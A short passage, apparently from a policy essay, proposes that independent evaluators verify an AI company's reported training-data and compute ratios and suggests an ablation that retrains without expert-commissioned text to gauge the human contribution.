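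Companies could still choose flattering pairs of models or tune the new recipe more carefully than the old one, so someone independent should check the runs. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessors have. The evaluators could confirm the ratios without publishing anything about the corpora, provided Anthropic gave up its right to redact the ratios.

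The company could begin to separate the contribution of people from that of machines by training on the new corpus again without the text it had commissioned from experts, then publishing how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. This experiment would be cheap for a company that spends billions of dollars on data, and the company may well have run it already.
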